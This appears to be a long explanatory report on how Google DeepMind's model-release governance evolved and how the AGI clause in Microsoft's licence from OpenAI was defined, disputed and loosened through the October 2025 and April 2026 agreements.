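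A year later the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept contracts without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. *Why I left Google DeepMind* is a first-hand account by an employee who campaigned against such a deal and wanted the company's ethical commitments "to hold under pressure". According to the commentary, the researcher Alex Turner resigned after he failed to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for essentially any purpose the government chose. Both accounts come from critics of the deal, so they are better evidence that staff objected than of what Google signed.

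Even if Google made a promise in 2014, these employees apparently could not enforce it. A promise about DeepMind's technology would also be hard to apply to models that the merged unit built.

### Who decides on Google's models today

Google's latest responsibility report, which Richardson and King (2026) announced in February in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, covers how the company approves new models and the products built on them. According to the report (Google, 2026), a forum inside Google DeepMind reviews model launches and approves releases, while products go through separate reviews. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* and an April 2025 post (Google DeepMind, 2025) describe two further councils.

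| Body | Who leads it or sits on it | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | A Google DeepMind body | Approves the release of models |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, both of Google DeepMind | Checks research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, and advises teams |
| AGI Safety Council | Led by Shane Legg | Analyses the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures |
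| AGI Futures Council | Google's senior managers and members of Alphabet's board | Complements the launch reviews |

The most dangerous models go through an extra step. Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Under a procedure Google DeepMind (2025) published in February 2025, a team whose model reaches such a level for misuse must write a safety case, a reasoned argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A "corporate governance body" then reviews the safety case before general release. The current version of the policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, dates from April 2026 and provides for outside parties to help inform and guide the company's approach "where required or appropriate". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, describes the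 new version as an improvement, mainly because it adds lower "tracked" levels that trigger assessment and precautions before a model reaches a critical level.

The people in these roles work for Google or sit on the board of its parent, Alphabet, and the outside parties advise. This is very different from an ethics board with sole control of AGI. Alphabet's directors answer to its shareholders, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the shareholder votes. One advantage over the 2014 board is that Google has published the names of the bodies and some of the people who run them.

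DeepMind's founders have had influence within this system, but their formal power has shrunk. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Hassabis gave up his post as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026 to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. He presented the move as his own decision and wrote that it would give him time to "help influence what is to come". Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the unit's chief technology officer, now runs it as a senior vice president and reports to Pichai.

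Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) anonymously that the laboratory was losing some of its independence by no longer having its own chief executive, and that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. Three engineers are too few to represent the whole staff, but a unit run by a senior vice president looks more like an ordinary department than one with its own chief executive. Google also had a commercial reason to tighten its control, because Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late and several leading researchers had left for competitors.

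In the same week, Google agreed to a looser arrangement with another of its senior scientists. Jeff Dean, who had worked there for 27 years, left with several colleagues to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. He told The New York Times that the company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interests. Google will invest in Discovery Loop and supply it with cloud computing, as it does for Anthropic, but Discovery Loop will be independent.

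## The AGI clause in Microsoft's licence from OpenAI, 2019 to mid-2025

Google owned DeepMind, so it had a claim to everything the laboratory built unless the 2014 agreement provided otherwise. Microsoft never owned OpenAI, but in return for money and computers it received a licence to OpenAI's technology that excluded AGI. The provisions that set this limit became known as the AGI clause.

For years, outsiders knew the clause only from OpenAI's public statements and from leaks. The original 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and early donor, brought against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and Microsoft. OpenAI and Microsoft had changed the clause in 2023, and most public knowledge of those changes comes from reports in The Information and Wired based on investor documents and anonymous sources.

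### The bargain of 2019

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. In March 2019 it announced a for-profit arm that could take investors' money, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI (2019) said it needed a lot of capital for computing power. The most obvious way to cover the cost was to build a product, it said, but "that would mean changing our focus". It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercialising them.

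Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so part of the $1 billion might come back to it as payment for computing, as Fortune (2019) pointed out. Microsoft (2019) advertised the partnership as a way to "deliver on the promise of artificial general intelligence", although AGI was the only thing its licence excluded. This probably seemed a small sacrifice at the time, because AGI looked remote and a large research customer would help Microsoft improve its data centres.

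Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, described a second safeguard to Fortune. He said OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and would refuse if licensing a pre-AGI system conflicted with its mission. OpenAI later gave up much of this freedom, since the licence the CMA examined in early 2025 was exclusive.

OpenAI's nonprofit board alone would decide when AGI had arrived. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) quotes OpenAI's website, which stated that such a system "is excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". The board had six members at one point, and VentureBeat asked what it meant for six people to make that decision on behalf of OpenAI and, in effect, the world.

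In 2019 Microsoft was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not taken it up, according to Fortune. A director from Microsoft would have seen the evidence for AGI and voted on whether it had been achieved, with an obvious conflict of interest. By March 2025 Microsoft no longer had the right to a seat.

The 36-page contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a short post by The Verge. The definition matches the one in OpenAI's Charter, except that the Charter says "systems". Microsoft could have argued that a collection of separate products, each better than people at one kind of job, was not a single system and therefore not AGI.

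OpenAI's public announcement described AGI differently, as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert and master more fields than any one person. A model could meet that description but not the contract's if, for example, it knew more chemistry, law and history than anyone alive but could not run a small office for a month without help.

### What Microsoft paid and what it got

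Microsoft invested about $13 billion between 2019 and early 2023: the first $1 billion, another $2 billion in 2021, and $10 billion in 2023.

In 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released that year. Microsoft received a copy of GPT-3 for its own products, while OpenAI kept the right to offer the model to everyone through its API. Musk complained publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) includes a text message in which Altman defended the deal to Musk. He wrote that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind without "many billions of dollars" and that Microsoft was the source that required the least compromise.

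Altman's message shows that "exclusive" was narrower than it sounded. It also shows that Microsoft had its own copy of GPT-3, so OpenAI could not have cut off Microsoft's access in a dispute.

Microsoft had its own reasons to want as much of the technology as possible. In April 2022, as it prepared to invest the $10 billion, chief executive Satya Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had chosen Microsoft's operating system for its personal computers in the early 1980s, and Microsoft went on to earn far more from the PC than IBM did. According to GeekWire's coverage of his testimony at the 2026 trial, Nadella called the investment a "one-way door". Microsoft could not afford to build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so its own AI teams were left short of computing power. Nadella testified that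 Microsoft was "outsourcing" much of its core IP development and taking on "a massive dependency", and therefore wanted access to the IP the partnership produced.

OpenAI also owed Microsoft a share of its revenue. The Information put it at 20 percent in late 2024, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone*. OpenAI then expected $4 billion of revenue for the year, so 20 percent of all of it would have been $800 million, owed even though the company was making a loss. The arrival of AGI apparently affected these payments as well as the licence. When the companies amended the deal in April 2026, they announced that the payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which suggests that this had not always been the case.

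### Capped returns

Separately from the AGI exclusion in Microsoft's licence, OpenAI capped investors' returns. The first outside investors in its for-profit arm could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a fund that invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

A cap that high matters only if the company succeeds on an enormous scale, and OpenAI's founders had considered that possibility. A 2018 term sheet, also among the trial exhibits, advised investors to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation" because nobody knew what role money would play after AGI. It also said that OpenAI's duty to its mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, was unimpressed when he read it and called it a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure".

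Microsoft's cap was much lower relative to its investment. In January 2023 its president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on $13 billion, about seven times the money. GeekWire reported testimony that a footnote provided for an annual increase of 20 percent from 2025. Four such increases would take $92 billion to roughly $190 billion. Nadella confirmed the figures but told the court that the return could just as easily have been zero. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) quotes him saying that the investments "worked out well because we took the risk".

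The cap and the exclusion could take effect at very different times. OpenAI might pay Microsoft its full return from sales of ordinary chatbots and never build AGI. Or it might build AGI early, when Microsoft had received almost nothing, and withhold the most valuable product of Microsoft's investment. An investor about to add $10 billion would have worried about the second case, which is probably why the 2023 agreement introduced another test.

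### The profit test of 2023

The Information reported in December 2024 that, under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. That total was about $100 billion. The Information attributed this to documents that OpenAI had given to investors, which are stronger evidence than an anonymous recollection, though such documents can simplify a contract. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the key passage.

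The claim changed as other outlets repeated it. Slashdot wrote of systems "generating $100 billion in profits", and Digital Watch reported in *AGI linked to profits in Microsoft and OpenAI agreement* that AGI would be reached only when OpenAI's systems generate profits above that amount. The original wording required only the *ability* to generate them. OpenAI could therefore have tried to meet the test with a credible forecast, years before it earned the profits, and the argument with Microsoft would have been about the forecast.

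The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the $100 billion figure as an addition to the Charter definition, though many readers took it as a replacement. In June 2025, Wired reported, citing a source familiar with the negotiations, that the contract had two separate tests. The board could still declare AGI under the Charter by itself. The newer test, called "sufficient AGI", depended on profits, and Microsoft had to agree that OpenAI had met it.

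| | AGI under the Charter definition | "Sufficient AGI" |
|---|---|---|
| Added | 2019 | 2023 |
| Test | One system outperforms people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's systems can generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors |
| Who decides | OpenAI's nonprofit board alone | OpenAI, with Microsoft's approval |
| Reported effect | Microsoft loses access to the AGI and income from it, but keeps earlier technology | OpenAI can end some of its agreements with Microsoft |
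| Evidence | Court exhibit for the definition, OpenAI's website for the board's role, Wired's source for the effect | The Information and Wired |

The published accounts don't make clear exactly which agreements "sufficient AGI" would have ended. They also conflict on whether Microsoft was entitled to AGI developed by 2030. The Decoder cites a source who told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by then, whether or not it counted as AGI. OpenAI's website, however, excluded AGI without giving a date. The source may have been thinking only of the profit test, which nobody expected OpenAI to meet by 2030. Microsoft fought over the clause in 2025, which it would have had little reason to do if it had been certain of getting everything until 2030. This suggests that the exclusion was still in force.

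According to Wired's source, Microsoft also could not use OpenAI's IP to pursue AGI, either by itself or through third parties. Without this restriction, the clause would have given OpenAI almost no protection, because Microsoft kept its rights to everything that came before AGI, and the last model before AGI might be only slightly weaker than AGI itself. Microsoft could have used that model's weights, some knowledge of how OpenAI trained it and some of the world's largest data centres to build AGI on its own.

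The ban on Microsoft pursuing AGI would have been hard to enforce. Microsoft was allowed to use OpenAI's models to improve its Copilot assistants, and each improvement would have made them better at office work. OpenAI would have had to show that Microsoft had gone from improving a product to pursuing AGI, and the evidence would have been inside Microsoft.

### Why both tests were weak

OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI under the Charter definition, and its own board would decide whether to declare it. The arrangement was less one-sided than it sounds, because the directors belonged to a nonprofit, had a duty to its mission, and mostly held no shares in the company. A declaration would also probably have led to a lawsuit and damaged relations with Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computers. Microsoft could have argued in court that the board had acted in bad faith, because US contract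 law generally requires a party with discretion to use it honestly. Even so, a company about to invest $10 billion would not normally let the recipient's directors decide when its rights end.

The profit test had the opposite flaw, because Microsoft had to approve the finding and would lose by doing so. Microsoft could dispute the forecasts, the accounting or the period over which to count profits. OpenAI's main recourse would have been to sue.

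The Charter definition was also hard to apply because it didn't specify how to measure AGI. In a 2024 complaint, which HackerNoon reprinted, Musk claimed that OpenAI had reached AGI with GPT-4, released in March 2023. He relied partly on Microsoft's own scientists, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early and incomplete version of AGI. Musk asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He was stretching the definition far, since GPT-4 could not do most jobs from start to finish. But the definition included no test score or list of occupations that a judge could use to reject the claim. Musk withdrew this complaint and later sued again in federal court.

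The 2026 trial did not settle what the definition meant either. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told jurors that "this isn't a technical case", according to The Information's account of the last day of argument. She limited discussion of AGI's risks because the jury had to decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. The contract's definition was in evidence, but nobody had to apply it to a real model.

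The profit test at least used a number, but profits depend on sales and spending as well as on how capable the models are. Late in 2024 OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If it had then made a profit of $20 billion every year, the total would have reached $100 billion only at the end of 2033. A test that counted only profits already earned would therefore not have been met for about a decade, however capable the models became.

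The threshold for "sufficient AGI" may also have been rising. The Information reported that the test depended on the maximum profits investors could receive, and according to the footnote in Microsoft's memo, the company's return would grow by 20 percent a year from 2025. If the contract linked the two, the expected profits OpenAI needed to meet the test would have grown by about a fifth each year. The public evidence does not establish this link, but it would follow from the test as The Information described it.

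### A threat that OpenAI did not have to carry out

OpenAI could benefit from the clause without ever declaring AGI. Suppose Microsoft valued its access to OpenAI's future models at $40 billion. Suppose it thought there was a one-in-five chance that the board would declare AGI early, and an even chance that a court would uphold the declaration. Its expected loss would be a tenth of $40 billion, or $4 billion. Microsoft should then be willing to concede up to $4 billion on other terms to remove the clause, even if it was convinced that OpenAI was nowhere near AGI.

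These numbers are invented, but the reasoning explains how two seemingly conflicting accounts from Wired's sources could both be right. One source said that Microsoft did not believe OpenAI would reach AGI by 2030, when the partnership was due to end. Another described the clause as OpenAI's ultimate leverage. Microsoft was worried that OpenAI's directors would announce AGI, which they could do at any meeting, and such an announcement was only loosely tied to the state of the technology.

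OpenAI's threat was only partly credible because it needed Microsoft too. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* argued that OpenAI was, if anything, more stuck with Microsoft than Microsoft was with OpenAI. Few other companies, mainly Amazon and Google, could meet OpenAI's need for computing power, and its agreement with Microsoft kept it from seeking other suppliers. If OpenAI had broken with its main supplier of computing power over a disputed definition, it might have been unable to train or run the system it was trying to protect.

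The threat also hurt both sides while it lasted. Microsoft had built its Copilot products on OpenAI's models and had to plan for losing the newest ones. This is a version of hold-up, but Microsoft had less to complain about than most firms in that position, because it had signed a contract that excluded AGI and had put in another $12 billion with the exclusion in place. It would have had a fair complaint if OpenAI had declared AGI as a bargaining move, without believing it.

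### The dispute of 2025

By late 2024 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a more conventional company and was renegotiating Microsoft's equity stake, its exclusive position as cloud provider and the revenue share. The AGI clause became part of these talks. Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati of The Information reported in June 2025, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*, that Microsoft wanted OpenAI to remove the clause and that OpenAI had so far refused.

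The two chief executives had already shown in public how far apart they were. In January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". In a podcast interview the following month, Nadella dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and proposed faster growth of the world economy as a better test. Each position suited the speaker's company under the contract. Nadella's test would have required OpenAI to wait for years of economic statistics before it could claim to have reached AGI.

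The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed whether an AI coding agent, a program that writes and tests software by itself, might count as AGI. It is hard to see how it could meet the Charter's standard of "most economically valuable work", because programmers earn only a small part of all wages. OpenAI could have argued that such an agent can automate other jobs indirectly, but that claim would depend on what the agent might build later. If the executives did consider the idea, it makes more sense as a negotiating move than as a reading of the Charter.

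Wired's report centred on an internal OpenAI research paper called "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities". An earlier version of the idea had become public in July 2024, when OpenAI presented a scale to its employees. Goldman describes the levels as follows:

1. Conversational chatbots.
2. Systems that solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools.
3. Agents that can take actions.
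4. AI that can aid in invention.
5. AI that can do the work of an entire organisation.

OpenAI's executives reportedly told staff that the company was on the first level of the scale and close to the second. Goldman noticed that AGI appeared nowhere on the scale and suggested that this might be deliberate. OpenAI could have claimed AGI at level 4, level 5 or some later point without contradicting the scale.

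The paper was a more serious attempt. According to Wired's sources, it was nearly ready at the end of 2024, when people inside OpenAI argued over whether to publish it. Precise statements about levels of ability could be used against the company. If OpenAI had published a scale that placed its best models near the bottom, and its board had declared AGI a year later, Microsoft's lawyers would have used the paper to dispute the declaration. Some sources told Wired that the relationship with Microsoft was a reason for the delay, while another blamed the paper's technical quality. OpenAI denied that it had held the work back to protect the relationship and called the levels an early attempt at terminology.

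The sources had their own positions in an internal argument, so their account of OpenAI's motive deserves some caution, but the incentive they described was real. A published measure could have made the Charter definition usable, and it would have helped Microsoft contest an early declaration of AGI. It might also have helped OpenAI one day, because the board would look much less opportunistic in court if it could point to a scale it had published years before. A vague definition was more useful to OpenAI during a negotiation than it would have been if the company had actually built AGI.

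Microsoft mainly feared losing the technology behind its products. Barry Briggs, an analyst who had worked at Microsoft for 12 years, wrote at the time that the company based much of its market leadership in AI on its exclusive access to OpenAI's models. Briggs (2025), in *CIO Talk*, discussed several ways to recognise AGI, including the Turing test, which measures whether people can tell a machine's conversation from a person's. Another was a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, by then head of AI at Microsoft, to give a system $100,000 and see whether it could turn the money into $1 million. Briggs concluded that recognising AGI would come down to a value judgment, which would make the clause difficult to resolve.

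OpenAI worried that without the clause, Microsoft might hold rights to OpenAI's most powerful system for as long as the licence lasted. It also worried about giving up its best bargaining chip while it still wanted Microsoft's consent to restructure. The companies settled in October 2025 by agreeing that an independent expert panel would verify whether AGI had been reached, and in April 2026 they removed the link between AGI and Microsoft's remaining rights.

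### Ridicule and defence

Commentators mocked the clause well before it became a problem. In 2023 Matt Levine, a finance columnist at Bloomberg, imagined OpenAI's board building a benign superintelligence, writing its investors a cheque for their capped return and saying "bye". The investors would have no legal recourse, because they had agreed to those terms. News of the profit test prompted more jokes, because a company that had promised AGI for the benefit of humanity now appeared to define it as a sum of money. *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of ‘AGI’*, a Gizmodo article from December 2024, called the arrangement "pie-in-the-sky thinking".

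The same article gives a fair summary of the clause's purpose. Unrestricted access to OpenAI's IP after AGI could concentrate too much power in Microsoft, while the cap on profits was supposed to return most of the gains to the public. Musk had raised much the same concern about Microsoft in May 2023, when he sent representatives to examine OpenAI's documents and texted that he was worried Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI". OpenAI's promise that AGI would benefit everyone would have meant little if Microsoft already had a permanent right to use it.

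The profit test was also a sensible condition for ending an investor's rights. The $100 billion was the amount that early investors could earn under the cap, so OpenAI would pass the test once it could pay them in full. The mistake was calling this "sufficient AGI". Few people would have joked about the test if the contract had simply ended Microsoft's rights once OpenAI could pay the capped returns.

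The vagueness of the Charter definition is also partly defensible, because nobody in 2019 could have written a reliable test for AGI. The best-known language model that year, OpenAI's GPT-2, could write a few plausible paragraphs, and any benchmark that seemed impossibly difficult then would probably have fallen to a system that was clearly not AGI. A board can consider things the drafters could not foresee, and directors with a duty to the mission are arguably better placed to judge them than a court. But this argument depends on the board being independent of the company's commercial interests. The crisis of November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and he returned within days, gave Microsoft and everyone else reason to doubt whether any board could use such a power against management's wishes.

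How much the clause benefited OpenAI depends on what it could have obtained without it. Altman told Musk in 2022 that he saw no alternative to the capped-profit structure, because OpenAI needed so much capital and wanted to keep a way to "give the AGI to humanity". OpenAI raised $13 billion from Microsoft over four years without formally selling it a right to AGI, which no other laboratory had managed. In exchange, OpenAI accepted, among other things, growing dependence on Microsoft for computers, so by 2025 it could not easily have used the right it had kept.

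## The October 2025 and April 2026 agreements

OpenAI and Microsoft settled their dispute on 28 October 2025 with a deal in which Microsoft also supported turning OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. Under that deal, reaching AGI would still have changed Microsoft's rights, but much less than before. The companies amended the deal on 27 April 2026, and reaching AGI now seems to have very little effect on the terms between them.

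Neither contract appears to be public. Outsiders depend mainly on two joint statements of about a page each, OpenAI (2025) and OpenAI (2026). Microsoft posted the same April text on its own site. Microsoft's filings and press reports add some details, though many of the press reports rely on unnamed sources.

### The expert panel

Before October 2025, OpenAI's board could declare AGI alone under the Charter definition, while the profit test needed Microsoft's approval. The new agreement left the declaration to OpenAI but required an independent expert panel to verify it. This ended the board's power to cut Microsoft off with a vote and Microsoft's power to block a finding of AGI by withholding consent.

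The companies did not disclose who would sit on the panel, who would choose its members, what definition of AGI the panel would apply or how long it could take. In commercial arbitration, each side often picks one member and those two pick a chair, who has the deciding vote. If the companies used that method, the choice of chair could matter more than the definition, because experts who accept the Charter's wording can still interpret it differently and reach opposite findings from the same test results.

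The panel would act only after OpenAI declared AGI. OpenAI had a financial reason to do that early, because it would owe Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel agreed. If OpenAI declared AGI while its revenue was $120 billion a year, and the panel took eight months, OpenAI would owe Microsoft another $16 billion at the 20 percent share that journalists have reported. A deadline for the panel would therefore have been valuable to OpenAI, but the companies have not mentioned one. They said that OpenAI would make its payments over a longer period, which probably means smaller instalments that could continue after the panel's finding.

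The joint statement gave no date on which the revenue share would end if AGI never came. On its earnings call the next day, Microsoft told investors that the revenue share, its exclusive IP rights and its exclusive right to host OpenAI's API would continue "until AGI or through 2030", according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. A listed company has good reason to be accurate with investors, but the remark was brief, and Microsoft may have taken the 2030 date from the separate provision on research. The April amendment later set the same end date for the revenue share, which makes Microsoft's version more plausible.

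### Models made after AGI

The 2019 terms excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence. In October 2025 OpenAI gave Microsoft rights to its models and products through 2032, including models made after AGI. These rights were exclusive until AGI and presumably non-exclusive afterwards. If the panel had verified AGI in 2028, Microsoft would have lost its exclusivity but could have kept putting OpenAI's newest models into its Copilot assistants for at least four more years.

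OpenAI attached a condition to the models made after AGI, which Microsoft would receive "with appropriate safety guardrails", a phrase the companies have not explained. It could mean only that Microsoft has to filter dangerous requests in its products, which would give OpenAI very little say over Microsoft's use of AGI. It could also mean that OpenAI may hold back a model's weights until Microsoft shows that it can protect them from theft, which would give OpenAI something close to a veto.

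Much would also depend on who decides what is "appropriate". The two companies sell AI to many of the same businesses, so Microsoft would suspect a commercial motive whenever OpenAI found Microsoft's precautions inadequate. If Microsoft judged its own precautions, it would have a reason to set the standard low. An independent panel could have settled such disagreements, but the only task the companies announced for their panel was verifying AGI.

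OpenAI also gained several smaller freedoms. Microsoft's rights no longer covered OpenAI's consumer hardware. OpenAI could release open-weight models, which anyone can download, if they met certain capability criteria, and it could sell API access to US national security customers on any cloud. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, so OpenAI no longer had to offer it that work first. In return, OpenAI committed to buy an additional $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

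### What counts as research IP

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research were due to end before its rights to models, when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. The companies defined research IP as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". It also included models that OpenAI intended only for internal use or research, but not model architecture, weights, inference code, fine-tuning code (for further training that adapts a finished model) or IP related to data-centre hardware and software. Microsoft kept its rights to all of these exclusions.

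If the research rights had ended in 2029, Microsoft could still have run OpenAI's latest commercial model, changed its behavior and sold it to customers. But it would no longer have been entitled to learn how OpenAI made the model, which presumably includes how OpenAI chose the training data, the order of the training stages, and which expensive experiments failed. Microsoft would have found it harder to train a successor by itself, although its engineers would still have known what they learned before 2029.

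The provision on internal models may have been the most important limit on Microsoft's access to AGI. Research IP includes models that OpenAI intends only for its own use, but not the weights of commercial models. Once Microsoft's rights to research IP had ended, OpenAI could therefore have kept a very capable system from Microsoft by not selling it. OpenAI would have lost the sales, but an AI system that designs better AI systems might be worth more inside the company than as a product. The companies have not explained how anyone would establish what OpenAI intended, or what would happen if OpenAI used a model internally for a year and then released it.

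### Microsoft's freedom to build AGI

According to Wired's source, the previous terms barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's IP to pursue AGI. The October agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's IP to do so before AGI had been declared, its models would be "subject to compute thresholds", presumably a ceiling on the computing power used to train them.

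The companies did not publish the ceiling or its unit, saying only that the thresholds were "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today". Such a ceiling becomes stricter as training systems grow, unless the contract raises it. If it was ten times the size of the largest systems in October 2025, and those systems tripled in size every year, they would pass it after a little over two years. Microsoft would then have to keep its training below the ceiling or build its largest models without OpenAI's IP.

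A ceiling on computing power is easier to enforce than a ban on pursuing AGI, because an auditor can check how many chips a company used and for how long. It is much harder to check whether a model uses OpenAI's IP, because engineers who have studied OpenAI's methods may apply them without copying any code.

Microsoft soon used its new freedom. Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, reported in June 2026 that the company had its own models to compete with OpenAI's. Microsoft also holds shares in Anthropic, and Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026) reported a $3.2 billion gain on them in a single quarter. The article described Microsoft's strategy as a mix of in-house and third-party models.

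### The Amazon deal and the April 2026 terms

The October agreement let OpenAI develop products jointly with other companies. OpenAI could offer API products built this way only on Azure, but non-API products could run on any cloud.

*Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) describes a deal that OpenAI and Amazon agreed in February 2026. Amazon's cloud division would be the exclusive third-party distributor of OpenAI Frontier, a platform on which businesses build and manage teams of AI agents. OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of computing capacity based on Amazon's Trainium chips, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI.

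The dispute that followed was probably about whether Frontier counted as an API product. OpenAI could argue that it was selling a finished application. Microsoft could answer that the agents worked by calling OpenAI's models, so Amazon was in effect selling API access. The Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action, but Microsoft did not sue. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, which cites The Information, the Amazon plan was the immediate cause of the new talks, and Altman and Nadella negotiated the changes personally.

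The table sets the April terms beside those of October. Entries rest on the joint statements unless marked.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Where OpenAI may sell | API products only on Azure until AGI, with an exception for US national security | Any cloud, but new products ship first on Azure |
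| Revenue share from OpenAI to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, with a total cap |
| Revenue share from Microsoft to OpenAI | 20 percent of sales of OpenAI's models through Azure (press reports) | None |
| Research IP | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030 | OpenAI is winding down transfers (its comment to the press) |

The announcement makes an exception to OpenAI's promise to launch products on Azure first if Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support the capabilities a product needs. Taken literally, the phrase requires both conditions, so OpenAI would still be bound by the promise if Microsoft could support a product but preferred not to. Foley took the phrase to mean "unable or unwilling", which makes more commercial sense. The contract may be clearer than the announcement.

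### Is the AGI clause dead?

The April statement does not use the term AGI. The companies wrote that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Foley inferred from this that the clause was gone. But the quoted words apply only to the revenue share, so by themselves they don't show what happened to Microsoft's licence.

The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*, a republished Financial Times report, stated outright that the companies had scrapped the clause. It quoted a person familiar with Microsoft's position, who said Microsoft had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty" and no longer feared that OpenAI would trigger the clause. The Decoder also reported that the clause was gone, but it listed OpenAI's announcement as its source and may only have been interpreting the announcement's wording.

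Comparing the two statements gives stronger evidence than any of these reports. Under the October terms, a verified finding of AGI would have ended the revenue share, Microsoft's exclusive licence, Azure's exclusive right to the API and the rights to research IP. By April the revenue share had a fixed end date, Microsoft had given up both kinds of exclusivity, and OpenAI was winding down the research transfers, so a finding of AGI would no longer end any of these arrangements. In October, OpenAI had already extended Microsoft's licence to models made after AGI. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US regulators, likewise describes its rights to OpenAI's IP in the business overview without any condition about AGI.

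It is less clear whether the ceiling on Microsoft's use of computing power still applies. It was in force until AGI had been declared, and the April statement does not mention it. An amendment normally leaves the rest of a contract in place, so the ceiling may remain, and someone may still have to decide when it lapses. The safety guardrails on models made after AGI may remain for the same reason. The clause that could have cut Microsoft off is almost certainly no longer in force, but other parts of the contract may still refer to AGI.

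### Research transfers and the years after 2032

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had set up a process "to no longer transfer frontier research IP", except for what Microsoft needs to commercialise the technology. OpenAI did not say when the transfers would stop. Microsoft had expected this access through 2030 unless AGI came first, so it may have given up more than four years of access.

The exception could be narrow or wide, and the companies have not published a list of what it covers. Microsoft needs to know how to run a model efficiently on its own chips, and it may need to know how OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. It could also plausibly argue that it needs some training methods to adapt a model for large customers.

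Accounts also differ on what happens after 2032. The companies announced a licence "through 2032", but the Financial Times reported that Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models after that year. Both could be right if Microsoft receives every model OpenAI develops by the end of 2032 and may keep using those models indefinitely. Such terms are common in software licensing, but nobody has reported that the companies agreed to them, and the newspaper may be wrong. The difference would be modest if Microsoft only kept old models, but very large if the licence also covered models OpenAI built after 2032.

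The companies described a "total cap" on OpenAI's payments, but a person familiar with the deal told the Financial Times that the cap was likely to be annual. Under a total cap, OpenAI could finish paying well before 2030 if its sales grew quickly, whereas an annual cap would require it to keep paying every year.

### What each side gained

Microsoft gained a licence that OpenAI's board could not end, and a share of OpenAI's revenue that would continue regardless of any technical breakthrough. According to the Financial Times, this share includes what OpenAI earns on rival clouds, so Microsoft makes money when a customer uses OpenAI's models through Amazon. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI 20 percent of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models.

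OpenAI gained access to customers who already use Amazon or Google and do not want to move to Azure. It could go ahead with the Amazon deal without a lawsuit from its largest cloud supplier, and it won a cap on its payments. In return, it gave up the chance to end those payments early by reaching AGI. If OpenAI had expected the panel to verify AGI at the end of 2028, and expected its own revenue to be $200 billion in each of the next two years, a 20 percent share for those years would come to $80 billion before any cap. OpenAI's willingness to give up the early exit suggests that it did not expect the panel to verify AGI soon, or that it valued selling on other clouds more.

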